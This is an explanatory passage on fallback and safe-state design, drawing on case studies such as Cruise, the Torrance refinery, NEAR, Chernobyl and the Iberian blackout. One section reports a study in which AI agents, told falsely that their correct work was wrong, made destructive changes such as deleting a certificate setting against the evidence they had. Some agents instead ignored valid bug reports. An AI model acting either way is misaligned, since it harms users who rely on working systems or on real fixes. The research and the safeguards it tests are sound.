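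According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the pullover to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the event as a side impact, so it pulled over as programmed when it should have made an emergency stop. Yet a camera on the left side of the car had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

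The destination largely satisfied the formal test, since a car parked at the side of the road is about as close to an invariant set as traffic allows. The fallback broke a constraint on the way there, and the software could not detect this because its estimate of the current state was wrong. Verifying the trajectory would not have helped if the verification had started from the same estimate.

Staying put would have blocked a lane for a while and risked a collision from behind, but those risks are minor compared with the chance of driving over somebody after a collision that the car has just registered. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such help after any detected collision, and that it not move at all until its software has determined unambiguously where every nearby person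 is, including anyone under the car. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the operators to keep the car where it was.

Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the lane quickly. The published reports do not establish this, but fixing one bad fallback could plausibly produce a worse one in this way.

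Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system, and the recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), describes the defect as a collision-detection subsystem that might improperly make the vehicle try to pull over after a crash. More reliable parts would therefore not have changed the outcome. Koopman cautions that Cruise paid for the investigation and that parts of the technical report are heavily redacted, so the published account is probably the most favorable one available.

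### A standby state that decayed

The Cruise fallback went wrong within two seconds, whereas a standby state at the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, lasted almost 44 hours before it ended in an explosion on February 18, 2015. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) explains how the state deteriorated while almost everyone was focused on a repair.

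The explosion happened in the unit that uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline. The powder circulates between a reactor, which contains oil vapor, and a regenerator, where air burns deposits off the powder. The regenerator's exhaust passes through an electrostatic precipitator, a filter that collects dust on charged plates and gives off sparks in normal use. Oil vapor must therefore never reach the air side of the unit.

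The refinery's standby mode was called Safe Park. It stopped the oil feed and closed the valves between the two sides, but left oil vapor in a distillation column connected to the reactor, and it left the precipitator on. Two barriers kept the vapor and the sparks apart:

- a plug of catalyst that should collect on top of the closed valve between reactor and regenerator
- steam in the reactor, at a higher pressure than the column, so that vapor could not flow back from the column.

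On Monday, February 16, a turbine in the exhaust line vibrated too strongly, and the control system put the unit into Safe Park. The valve closed, but six years of abrasive powder had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in it. Within minutes the catalyst had run out through the gap, leaving only the steam as a barrier.

After operators had tried four times to restart the turbine, managers decided to open it up. They reused a special permit from a similar job in 2012, which set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour. Nobody had calculated that figure. On Wednesday morning steam was coming out of the flange that the workers had to close off, so a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour, still well above the permitted minimum. The pressure in the reactor fell below that in the column, and oil vapor flowed back through the worn valve toward the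 precipitator. Workers' gas alarms started going off at 8:07. Operators raised the steam flow again, but too late to stop the precipitator from exploding at 8:48.

Debris landed within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid but did not hit them. Four contractors needed first aid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery* (2017).

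The same job had gone well in 2012 with a slightly lower steam flow, about 6,500 pounds an hour. But the catalyst plug was in place then, and the pressure in the column was about half as high. In 2015 a leaking heat exchanger was letting light oil into the column, where it evaporated and raised the pressure. A successful use of a fallback state is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe next time, unless someone checks that the conditions are still the same.

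Safe Park was an invariant set only as long as something kept the reactor pressure above the column pressure, and the control system did not do this. The operators relied on the steam flow and the valve position, which normally matched the state of the two barriers but did not measure it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests measuring the pressure difference and the catalyst level directly. The gas detectors also depended on normal operation. They measured carbon monoxide, on the assumption that any escaping oil vapor would partly burn in the hot regenerator, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cold for that.

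The deeper fallback was a complete shutdown. ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it, so no limit existed at which operators had to shut down. That morning, a manager wrote in notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", referring to the special permit, but the work continued. Restarting from Safe Park was quicker than restarting from cold, and the company believed a full shutdown carried its own dangers. That concern may have been reasonable, but nobody compared those dangers with the risk of relying on one barrier.

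For any standby state, the designer should write down which quantities its safety depends on, how to measure them directly, and the values at which the system must move to a deeper fallback. It also helps to set a time limit after which someone must review the state, even if every reading looks normal.

### Robots that need power to stay safe

An emergency stop on a factory machine commonly cuts the power to the motors. This works well for a machine that is bolted to the floor and comes to rest without power. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance, so standing is no longer a safe state once the power is cut.

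This leaves little time. In a rough calculation that treats the robot as a weight at the top of a stiff one-meter pole, gravity increases a lean from 2 degrees to about 30 degrees in 1.1 seconds. A real robot with limp joints would crumple as well as tip over, and it could hurt anyone standing next to it. On a staircase, it could also fall onto people farther down.

When the power fails, a robot arm without brakes sinks under the weight of its load, and a gripper that holds by suction or an electromagnet lets go. Some grippers lock instead. This protects the load, but it's the wrong response if the gripper has closed on somebody's hand.

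Designers can fit brakes that springs clamp shut when the power fails. They can also make the robot stop under power, by kneeling or putting the load down, and cut the power only afterwards. The controlled stop takes longer and relies on the controller, which may be the part that has failed. The robot therefore also needs an independent cutoff, such as one that cuts the power if the controlled stop has not finished within a set time. The robot then falls only as a last resort, and keeping people at a distance reduces the harm a fall can do.

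### Holding still compared with backing away

Moving may be a better fallback than freezing, even for a robot that can freeze safely. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared four fallbacks in simulation. A robot arm carried a carton past a battery with two exposed terminals 50 millimeters apart. The carton stood in for a conductive object, which can short-circuit the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once. The researchers counted an episode as hazardous if the carton came within 20 millimeters of both.

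OpenVLA, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, controlled the arm. A separate filter projected the carton's position three control steps ahead, and if the result was too close to the terminals it replaced the model's command with a fallback:

- Holding cancels the commanded change of position.
- Retreat moves the carton in the direction that gains the most clearance.
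- Sampled search goes through a fixed set of alternatives, starting with those most like the original command, and takes the first that the filter permits.
- Barrier projection calculates a correction that is as small as possible while keeping enough clearance, and holds still if it finds none.

The experimenters tried each fallback with three definitions of "too close", based on the distance to both terminals, to either one, or a combination. Each comparison used 192 episodes with matching random seeds. The table gives the range across the three definitions.

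| Fallback | Share of tasks completed | Share of episodes with a hazard | Share of commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.448 | 0.269 | – |
| Holding | 0.137–0.146 | 0.036–0.047 | 21–22% |
| Retreat | 0.427–0.443 | 0.016–0.021 | 1.7–2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 0.438–0.469 | 0.109–0.156 | 1.6–1.9% |
| Sampled search | 0.391–0.516 | 0.164–0.359 | 3.4–4.0% |

Holding lowered the success rate by 0.28 to 0.30 compared with retreat, without reducing the hazard any further. Judging by the last column, this may be because an arm that holds still stays next to the forbidden region, so the filter is likely to reject the model's next command too, and the robot gets stuck. The two small corrections let the robot keep working but left far more hazard than retreat did. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the carton staying near the boundary, where further movement can easily bring it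 too close. With one of the three definitions, sampled search produced more hazards than no filter.

Retreat had a smaller advantage over holding with a second model, which carried a bowl. Both had a success rate of 0.562, compared with 0.594 without a filter. Retreat reduced the hazard from 0.094 to 0.062, while holding left it unchanged. The large disadvantage of holding in the first task was therefore partly due to the task itself.

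The filter also received exact positions and sizes from the simulator. When Cao and colleagues added errors to the carton's size, with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters, the hazard rate under retreat rose from 0.016 to 0.120 by the either-terminal definition. The study used no real batteries or electrical model. Backing away is a good fallback when the robot can locate the danger and has clear space to move into. The Cruise car could not reliably detect what was around or beneath it, so holding still would have been much better.

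### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

All the fallbacks described so far stop some or all of the system's work. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a failure by going to a safe state, which usually means stopping. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function despite the failure, generally with duplicate parts.

Fail-safe design is simpler and cheaper to build, but it creates problems later. These include unfinished work, harm to people who depended on that work or whose way is now blocked, and the risk that the safe state deteriorates before anyone arrives. Fail-operational design requires much of the expense and effort up front. Zheng and colleagues say redundancy is the most robust approach but is expensive and heavy. They add that the logic for handing control from one unit to another, such as a vote among several computers, can itself fail, and that research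 on safety algorithms tends to neglect this.

In the basement pump example, suppose that nobody reaches the basement in time after one alarm in ten. Stopping the pump then causes an average loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20 units per alarm. A second pump that fails to take over one time in twenty reduces this to 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1 unit. If it costs 60 units to buy and maintain, it pays for itself at the fourth alarm. But if the pumps share a power supply and, half of the time, whatever stops the first also disables the second, the second pump fails in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of cases. The average loss is then 10.5 units per alarm, and the second pump does not pay for itself until the seventh alarm.

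This kind of calculation matters less when no safe resting state is within reach. An aircraft in flight, a robot halfway up a staircase or a spacecraft in the middle of an orbit-insertion burn has to keep functioning for a while, even after a fault. It therefore needs some fail-operational capability, but only until it reaches a state where it can stop.

Many practical designs combine the two in this way. Zheng and colleagues mention Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has redundant brakes and steering so that the car stays controllable when a component fails. The designer of such a system has to use the distance to the nearest acceptable stopping place to work out how long the duplicate parts must last. A car may need only a few seconds of backup steering on an ordinary street, but several minutes in a long tunnel without a shoulder.

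## Deciding when to trigger a fallback

Even a fallback that rests on sound assumptions and leads to a good state can do harm if it starts at the wrong moment. The designer has to decide in advance how much evidence of a fault is enough to trigger it. That depends on the consequences of acting on a false alarm and of ignoring a real one.

### A trigger rule for the pump

Let p be the chance that the bearing alarm in the basement is real when it sounds, and q the chance that nobody comes within the next six hours. Losing the pump counts as a loss of 20 units and losing the generator as a loss of 200, as before. We assume for now that a real fault destroys the pump at once if it keeps running.

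Stopping saves the pump, but the generator floods if nobody comes. The expected loss is 200q, whether or not the alarm is real. If the pump keeps running, a false alarm costs nothing. A real fault costs the pump, and then the water rises anyway, so the expected loss is p(20 + 200q). Stopping is better when this is more than 200q, which means

p > 200q / (20 + 200q).

The table shows the threshold for three values of q, and the expected losses when half of all alarms are real.

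| Chance that nobody comes (q) | Loss from stopping | Loss from continuing, if p = 50% | Stop only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 12 | 17% |

The pump and sensor are the same in every row, but an owner who can reliably get someone to the basement should stop the pump even on a doubtful alarm, while one who often can't should stop it only when the fault is very likely.

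Suppose that half of the alarms are real and q is 0.3. The owner's best option is to let the pump run, at an average loss of 40 units per alarm. A perfect sensor would reduce this only to 30, because the owner would still lose 60 units by stopping the pump for each real alarm. A device that reliably calls a mechanic would lower q to 0.02 and the average loss to 4. It is therefore worth pricing a better way to call for help before paying for better detection.

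Assuming that a real fault destroys the pump at once favors stopping. If half of all worn bearings last until a mechanic arrives, the expected loss from continuing halves and the threshold doubles. It becomes 33% for q = 0.02 and 150% for q = 0.3. No alarm can reach 150%, so in that case the pump should not have an automatic stop.

The same rule works for other fallbacks. Let F be the extra loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from failing to act on a real fault. The system should act when p is greater than F/(F + M). For the pump, F is 200q and M is 20. If the fallback does not reduce the loss even when the fault is real, M is zero or negative, and the system should not use it however certain the fault is.

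### False alarms

p can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the bearing is worn in one check out of 1,000, and the sensor is right 99% of the time for both worn and healthy bearings. In 100,000 checks, it will detect 99 of the 100 worn bearings but also give 999 false alarms. Only 9% of its alarms are real, which is too few to justify stopping the pump in any row of the table. The over-voltage protection on Lunar Trailblazer did even worse, tripping four times at a harmless voltage.

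A second reading helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first reading's errors. About 98 of the 99 real alarms would repeat, but only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so p would rise to 91%. But if an electrical disturbance affects both readings, the second adds almost nothing. A different kind of sensor, such as one that measures the motor's current, is usually a better check than a second reading from the same sensor.

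### The price of waiting

Checking takes time, and the fault may do its damage in the meantime. Suppose the check is always right, and let w be the chance that a real fault destroys the pump before the check is finished. Compared with stopping at once, checking first saves (1 − p) × 200q by avoiding needless stops, but loses p × w × 20 in destroyed pumps.

With p and w both at 50%, the check costs 5 units. If q is 0.3 it saves 30, so the owner should check first. If q is 0.02 it saves only 2, and it is better to stop the pump and ask questions afterwards. (Engineers who set protective trips in power grids weigh the same two costs.)

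Some fallbacks also need time to prepare. The situation can change during that time, so the system should look again before it acts.

### NEAR's aborted engine burn

On December 20, 1998, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft fired its main engine for a planned 15-minute burn to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board reported in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) that the engine shut down because engineers had set a safety threshold too low. To guard against uncontrolled thrust, the software aborted any burn in which the spacecraft accelerated sideways at more than 0.10 meters per second squared. The normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15.

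The software averaged four readings before comparing them with the threshold. But the sensor took 100 readings a second, so the average covered only 0.04 seconds, too short to smooth out the jolt. The board thought the software should have ignored the sensor during start-up, or at least used a higher threshold or more smoothing. The team could have seen this from the engine's only previous firing in space, in July 1997, which produced a similar jolt, but nobody recognized its significance.

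A false abort should have done little harm, because the team had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. But the script of commands that ran after an abort was missing the command to switch the craft from steering with thrusters to steering with reaction wheels. The craft began using its thrusters to turn toward its safe orientation, and the script then cut their power. The wheels could not stop the turn in time, so the craft rotated past the Sun. The craft lost contact with Earth 37 seconds after the engine started.

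The onboard software detected the excess momentum and prepared to remove it by firing thrusters. It first had to warm them up, which should have taken 30 minutes but took 37 because of a software error. The board believes the craft had settled into the right orientation, facing the Sun, for most of that time. Removing the momentum then disturbed that orientation again. Because of the missing command, the thrusters also fired to correct the craft's pointing, which added momentum and set off another round of firing. Engineers later changed the settings for burns so that the software would skip the warm-up at a lower level of momentum.

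The fault protection next switched to a spare control unit, which restored the normal settings. This soon ended the trouble in simulations but not in flight, and after 128 simulations the board still could not fully explain why. NEAR was out of contact for 27 hours, removed momentum 15 times and lost 29 kilograms of fuel.

Without help from the ground, the fault protection kept the battery from running down completely, and when contact resumed the craft was stable, facing the Sun and fully charged. The board also thought the fault protection might have prolonged the recovery. When the voltage was low, it switched off the data recorders, which erased most of the evidence.

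A new burn on January 3, 1999, put NEAR on course to reach Eros 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but little or no margin. According to the board, the craft could probably have made a backup burn and entered orbit on the original schedule if the script had not contained the error. The low threshold alone would have done little harm, so most of F, the loss from acting on a false alarm, came from the script error.

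A designer can't set a sensible trigger threshold without knowing what the fallback does to a healthy system. Nobody on the team had simulated an abort with the actual command scripts before the burn. When engineers did so afterwards, every simulation showed the harm the script caused.

### An emergency shutdown that added reactivity

NEAR's abort script was wrong whenever it ran. An action can also be safe in most states and dangerous in a few. The emergency shutdown of the Chernobyl reactor was such an action, and on April 26, 1986, it was triggered in one of the dangerous states. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their first account of the disaster.

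An emergency shutdown, or scram, drives neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor core to stop the chain reaction. At Chernobyl, most rods also had a section of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod, graphite filled the space the absorbing part had left, instead of cooling water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so raising the rod increased the chain reaction more than it would have if water had filled the space.

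The core was 7 meters high. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 meters of water above it and another 1.25 meters below. A shutdown from that position worked as follows:

1. The rod began to move down, and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. This increased reactivity there, which means that it helped the chain reaction to grow.
2. The absorbing part entered from the top and reduced reactivity in the upper core.
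3. The absorber worked its way down. A complete insertion took 18 seconds.

A rod already partly in the core could start reducing reactivity as soon as it moved, but almost all of the rods were fully raised that night. The chain reactions in the top and bottom of the core were also running almost independently, so absorbing neutrons at the top did little to control the bottom. In the reactor's condition at the time, extra steam increased its power, which produced more steam.

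According to the timeline in NEI Magazine, the operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for rapidly rising power went off three seconds later. The operating log recorded severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

INSAG-7 concludes that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge that destroyed the reactor. Falling coolant flow had probably already increased the amount of steam, and inserting the raised rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". D'Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, simulated the first seconds of the shutdown with a three-dimensional model of the core, starting from a power distribution similar to the one recorded about two minutes earlier. The results agreed well with a simulation annexed to INSAG-7 but could not account for the signals of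 excessive power. The evidence that the rods could add reactivity is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they contributed to the surge.

Pressing the button earlier might not have helped. The agency's 1986 report said that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 withdraws this claim. That shutdown would have inserted the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

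The operators also could not easily tell that the shutdown had become dangerous. They were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they understood this as a rule for balancing the power. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. Even a correct figure would not have been enough, because it did not show whether each rod could act quickly from its position.

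If a fallback is safe only in some states, the designer can allow it to trigger only in those states or keep the system out of the others. Restricting the trigger is of little use for an emergency shutdown, because blocking the shutdown leaves a runaway reactor running. Keeping the system out of the other states requires a limit that it enforces before any emergency, such as one on how far operators can raise the control rods.

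Soviet engineers had this opportunity. They discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief design organization told other plants that it would restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but it never did. Many thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they arose at Chernobyl "in almost every detail".

INSAG-7 therefore shifts much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the institutions behind it. It still criticizes the operators, especially for changing a test procedure on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. After the accident, engineers changed the rods, made the shutdown faster and added fixed absorbers to the core.

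### AI agents that give in to false complaints

An AI agent may start a recovery action after receiving a message that its work is wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when such a message is false. They built 365 tasks in areas such as coding, file management and banking. In each scored run, the work was correct before the complaint arrived. The agent had either just done and checked the work itself or taken over earlier work that came with records explaining it.

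The complaint blamed the existing work for a later problem without naming a fix. The records supported the work, but the evidence that would have settled the matter was in an outside system that the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The researchers measured harm by running a fixed set of ordinary events on the work as the agent left it and counting the failures.

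In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate setting for a website fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections. It removed the setting anyway, a change that would make all 60 test connections fail. Even if the manager had been right, deleting the setting would not have supplied a correct certificate, so the change had no benefit to weigh against the outage.

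Mao and colleagues ran 14 models, all released by August 2026, in the agent software Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate, and MiniMax M2.7 did so in 60.06%, the highest. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change. When the strongest models damaged correct work, they were more likely to have first found and cited the evidence supporting it. Better detection would not have prevented those cases, because the agent already had the evidence and acted against it.

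The researchers then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each in four kinds of agent software. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged the work in 41.89% of runs.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| An instruction to present new, checkable evidence from the workspace before undoing verified work | 13.15% |
| A gate that blocks destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.91% |
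| The same gate, active only when the transcript shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.82% |

These reductions are large, but every complaint in the test was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have scored perfectly. The workspace also lacked the facts needed to judge the complaints, so an agent that followed the instruction strictly could not have undone anything. In real use, the same instruction could block a necessary repair whenever the proof of the fault is in someone else's system.

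*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) also tested valid complaints. In one small coding experiment, rules telling the agent to stand firm led it to leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. Ordinary coding tests reveal little about the balance between standing firm and revising because, as *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) points out, they mainly reward agents for resolving issues and give no credit for leaving working code alone.

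Bui proposes instead that the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. If the complaint is vague and the agent is confident in the claim, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it checks that point. Recording confidence first matters because a complaint with no details lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong, so they raised p in the trigger rule without evidence of a fault.

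Bui tried this on 20 reports and calculations with five Gemini models. In 75 trials, the drafts were correct and the complaints were false. In the other 25, the drafts were flawed and the complaints were valid.

| Method | Correct drafts broken | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

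To compare the methods, Bui weights each kind of error by its cost. If false and valid complaints are equally common, the expected cost per complaint is half of

(cost of breaking correct work × share broken) + (cost of missing a defect × share missed).

Using the early record reduces the share of correct drafts that get broken by 42.7 percentage points, but increases the share of defects left unfixed by 4 points. It is therefore the better choice unless a missed defect does more than about ten times as much harm as a broken draft. That ratio is rough because the 4 points represent a single draft out of 25. If an agent maintains something like a medical record or a safety system, a missed defect could do far more harm than that, so a designer would need a much larger test with valid complaints before relying on the method.

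## Checking how a fallback interacts with other controllers

A trigger rule that is right for one machine can be wrong when many machines follow it. Suppose 40 houses on a street have the same pump, the same bearing alarm and the same mechanic, who needs half an hour per visit. On an ordinary day one alarm sounds, and the chance q that nobody comes within six hours is 0.02. The expected loss is 4 units if the pump stops and 12 if it keeps running, so stopping is better. Then lightning sets off all 40 alarms. The mechanic, who cannot tell which alarms are real, reaches 12 basements in six hours, so q rises to 28/40, or 0.7. If half the alarms are real, the expected loss per pump is now 200 × 0.7 = 140 units for stopping and 0.5 × (20 + 140) = 80 for running. Running is therefore better, but if all 40 pumps stop as designed, 28 generators flood.

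Fallbacks can also interfere with each other without sharing a mechanism, when one changes something that another controller measures. This happened across Spain's power grid on April 28, 2025.

### Voltage, reactive power and oscillation

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

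Voltage drives current through a line. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage crosses a threshold.

The grid uses alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Part of the power only moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields in the equipment and does no useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr), while useful power is measured in megawatts (MW). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A surplus in one area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it.

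A long power line does both. It produces a nearly constant amount Q, and absorbs an amount that depends on the current I and a property of the line called its reactance, X:

net production ≈ Q − XI².

When the current halves, the absorption falls to a quarter. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage, and operators connect large coils called reactors to lower it.

After a disturbance, power can swing back and forth (oscillate) between generators in distant regions. The damping ratio measures how quickly the swings fade. At 6%, each swing is almost a third smaller than the one before. At zero the swings continue, and below zero they grow, so operators have good reason to act fast when damping is low. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how swings on the lines between Oregon and California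 grew from about 25 to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds in August 1996 and blacked out much of the western grid.

### How damping the swings raised the voltage

Two oscillations crossed the Spanish grid in the half hour before the blackout. The first, at 0.63 cycles a second, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, at about 0.2 cycles a second, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with Spain and Portugal swinging against eastern Europe. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for such cases.

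| Action | Reason for it | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect transmission lines | Ties the regions together more firmly | More lines produce reactive power, and each carries less current |
| Cut exports to France by reducing solar output in the south | Reduces the flow between regions | Lines carry less current and absorb less |
| Disconnect reactors | Voltage had dipped during the swings | Removes equipment that absorbs reactive power |

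All of these actions raise the voltage. Bialek counts ten reconnected 400 kV lines, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count 11 lines in all. The operators also set the direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power. By 12:32 the swings had faded and the voltage was below 420 kV, within the permitted range, so the recovery actions appeared at that point to have worked.

Then the voltage rose quickly. The table gives the panel's sequence, as ENTSO-E and Power Magazine report it.

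| Time (p.m.) | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| Same minute | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same minute | Net demand in local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the plants behind it with it | 355 MW |
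| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | – |

Under Spanish rules, the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr, which stopped when the transformer disconnected.

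Disconnecting at high voltage is a sensible fallback for a single plant, because it protects the equipment and the grid can replace the lost power. But each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at its neighbors, whose relays then disconnected them too. The Granada transformer disconnected when the main grid beside it was at only 417.9 kV. A relay may measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the main grid's voltage looks normal.

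The last fallback, load shedding, also made the problem worse. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and load shedding automatically disconnects customers to restore the balance. The panel found that it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Bialek points out that customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further.

Operators still had reactors that could have absorbed the surplus, as only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. But someone had to decide to connect the rest and then do it by hand, which was impossible in the final 38 seconds.

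### What is settled about the blackout and what is not

The panel firmly concludes that the operators' actions damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, and that the plants that disconnected raised it further. It does not treat the damping measures as the only cause. Its simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it also blames the narrow gap between the permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The causes of many early disconnections remain unknown because nobody had good data on small plants.

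The parties disagree about who failed. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that plants disconnected when they should have stayed on, that conventional generators absorbed too little reactive power, and that its own reactors worked correctly. The panel found evidence for the first two points. Some relays had thresholds below the required level or no time delay, and several large generators often missed their reactive-power targets. But the panel also criticized the reliance on manual reactors, and it did not assign liability. According to Bialek, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

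Studies also disagree about how well the damping measures worked. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the US research institute EPRI found damping close to zero during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the measures were fairly ineffective. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, however, report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% at around 12:08 and, in the later oscillation, to about 4% at around 12:21.

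These findings conflict less than they seem to. EPRI's estimates cover periods around 12:04 and 12:19, when the swings had just begun and the measures had had little time to work. EPRI also concedes that it lacked the data to track damping through the day. But an oscillation caused by a faulty plant ends when the plant stops causing it, so the improvement at 12:08 does not prove that the reconnected lines were responsible. Computer models support the general idea that lines add damping, though the amount depends on the line. In a model of the 1996 western grid, removing one of three lines cut the damping ratio from 4.8% to about 2%, while removing another cut it to −4.1%, and swings grow when the ratio is negative.

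The test of excess harm requires comparing the measures with the operators' other options. Ignoring the swings would have been unsafe. EPRI suggests starting hydroelectric plants, which can both damp oscillations and control voltage, and says it is unclear why the operators did not. They could also have taken the same measures but connected reactors before the voltage rose, which would have required someone to treat damping and voltage as one problem.

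### Retries that keep a service overloaded

A program that gets no answer from a server usually sends its request again. This is reasonable for one program, since many faults last only a moment, although a retry can also carry out the same change twice. When thousands of programs retry, they can cause a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original fault has gone.

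Take a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. A brief fault makes every request fail, and each client retries three times. The load becomes

600 × (1 + 3) = 2,400 requests a second.

The fault ends, but the server now has more than twice the work it can handle. Suppose its queue holds 5,000 requests and clients give up after two seconds. A new request waits five seconds, so the answer arrives three seconds after the client has given up. The server runs at full speed without completing anything useful, the clients keep retrying, and the load stays at 2,400 requests per second.

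The failure lasts because clients retry while the server is still working on requests they have already abandoned. Retries alone would not sustain it. If the waiting line held only 1,000 requests and the server refused the rest at once, accepted requests would get an answer in about a second, and 1,000 of the 2,400 attempts, or 42%, would succeed. Clients would then make about 2.1 attempts per request, and the load would fall to about 1,270. At that load, 79% of attempts would succeed, the load would fall to about 760, and the service would have recovered.

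Whether retries overload a server also depends on how busy the service is. At night, with 200 new requests a second, retrying each one three times produces a total load of only 800 requests a second, which the server can handle. A team that tests its retry rule at night may conclude that it is harmless.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations in which retries kept the failure going in more than half of the cases. Overload can also persist because something reduces the service's capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes four classes of failure, based on whether the initial shock adds work or removes capacity, and which of these the sustaining effect does.

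### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and databases, describes an outage in its Northern Virginia region in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 until the next afternoon, but the original fault accounted for less than three hours of it.

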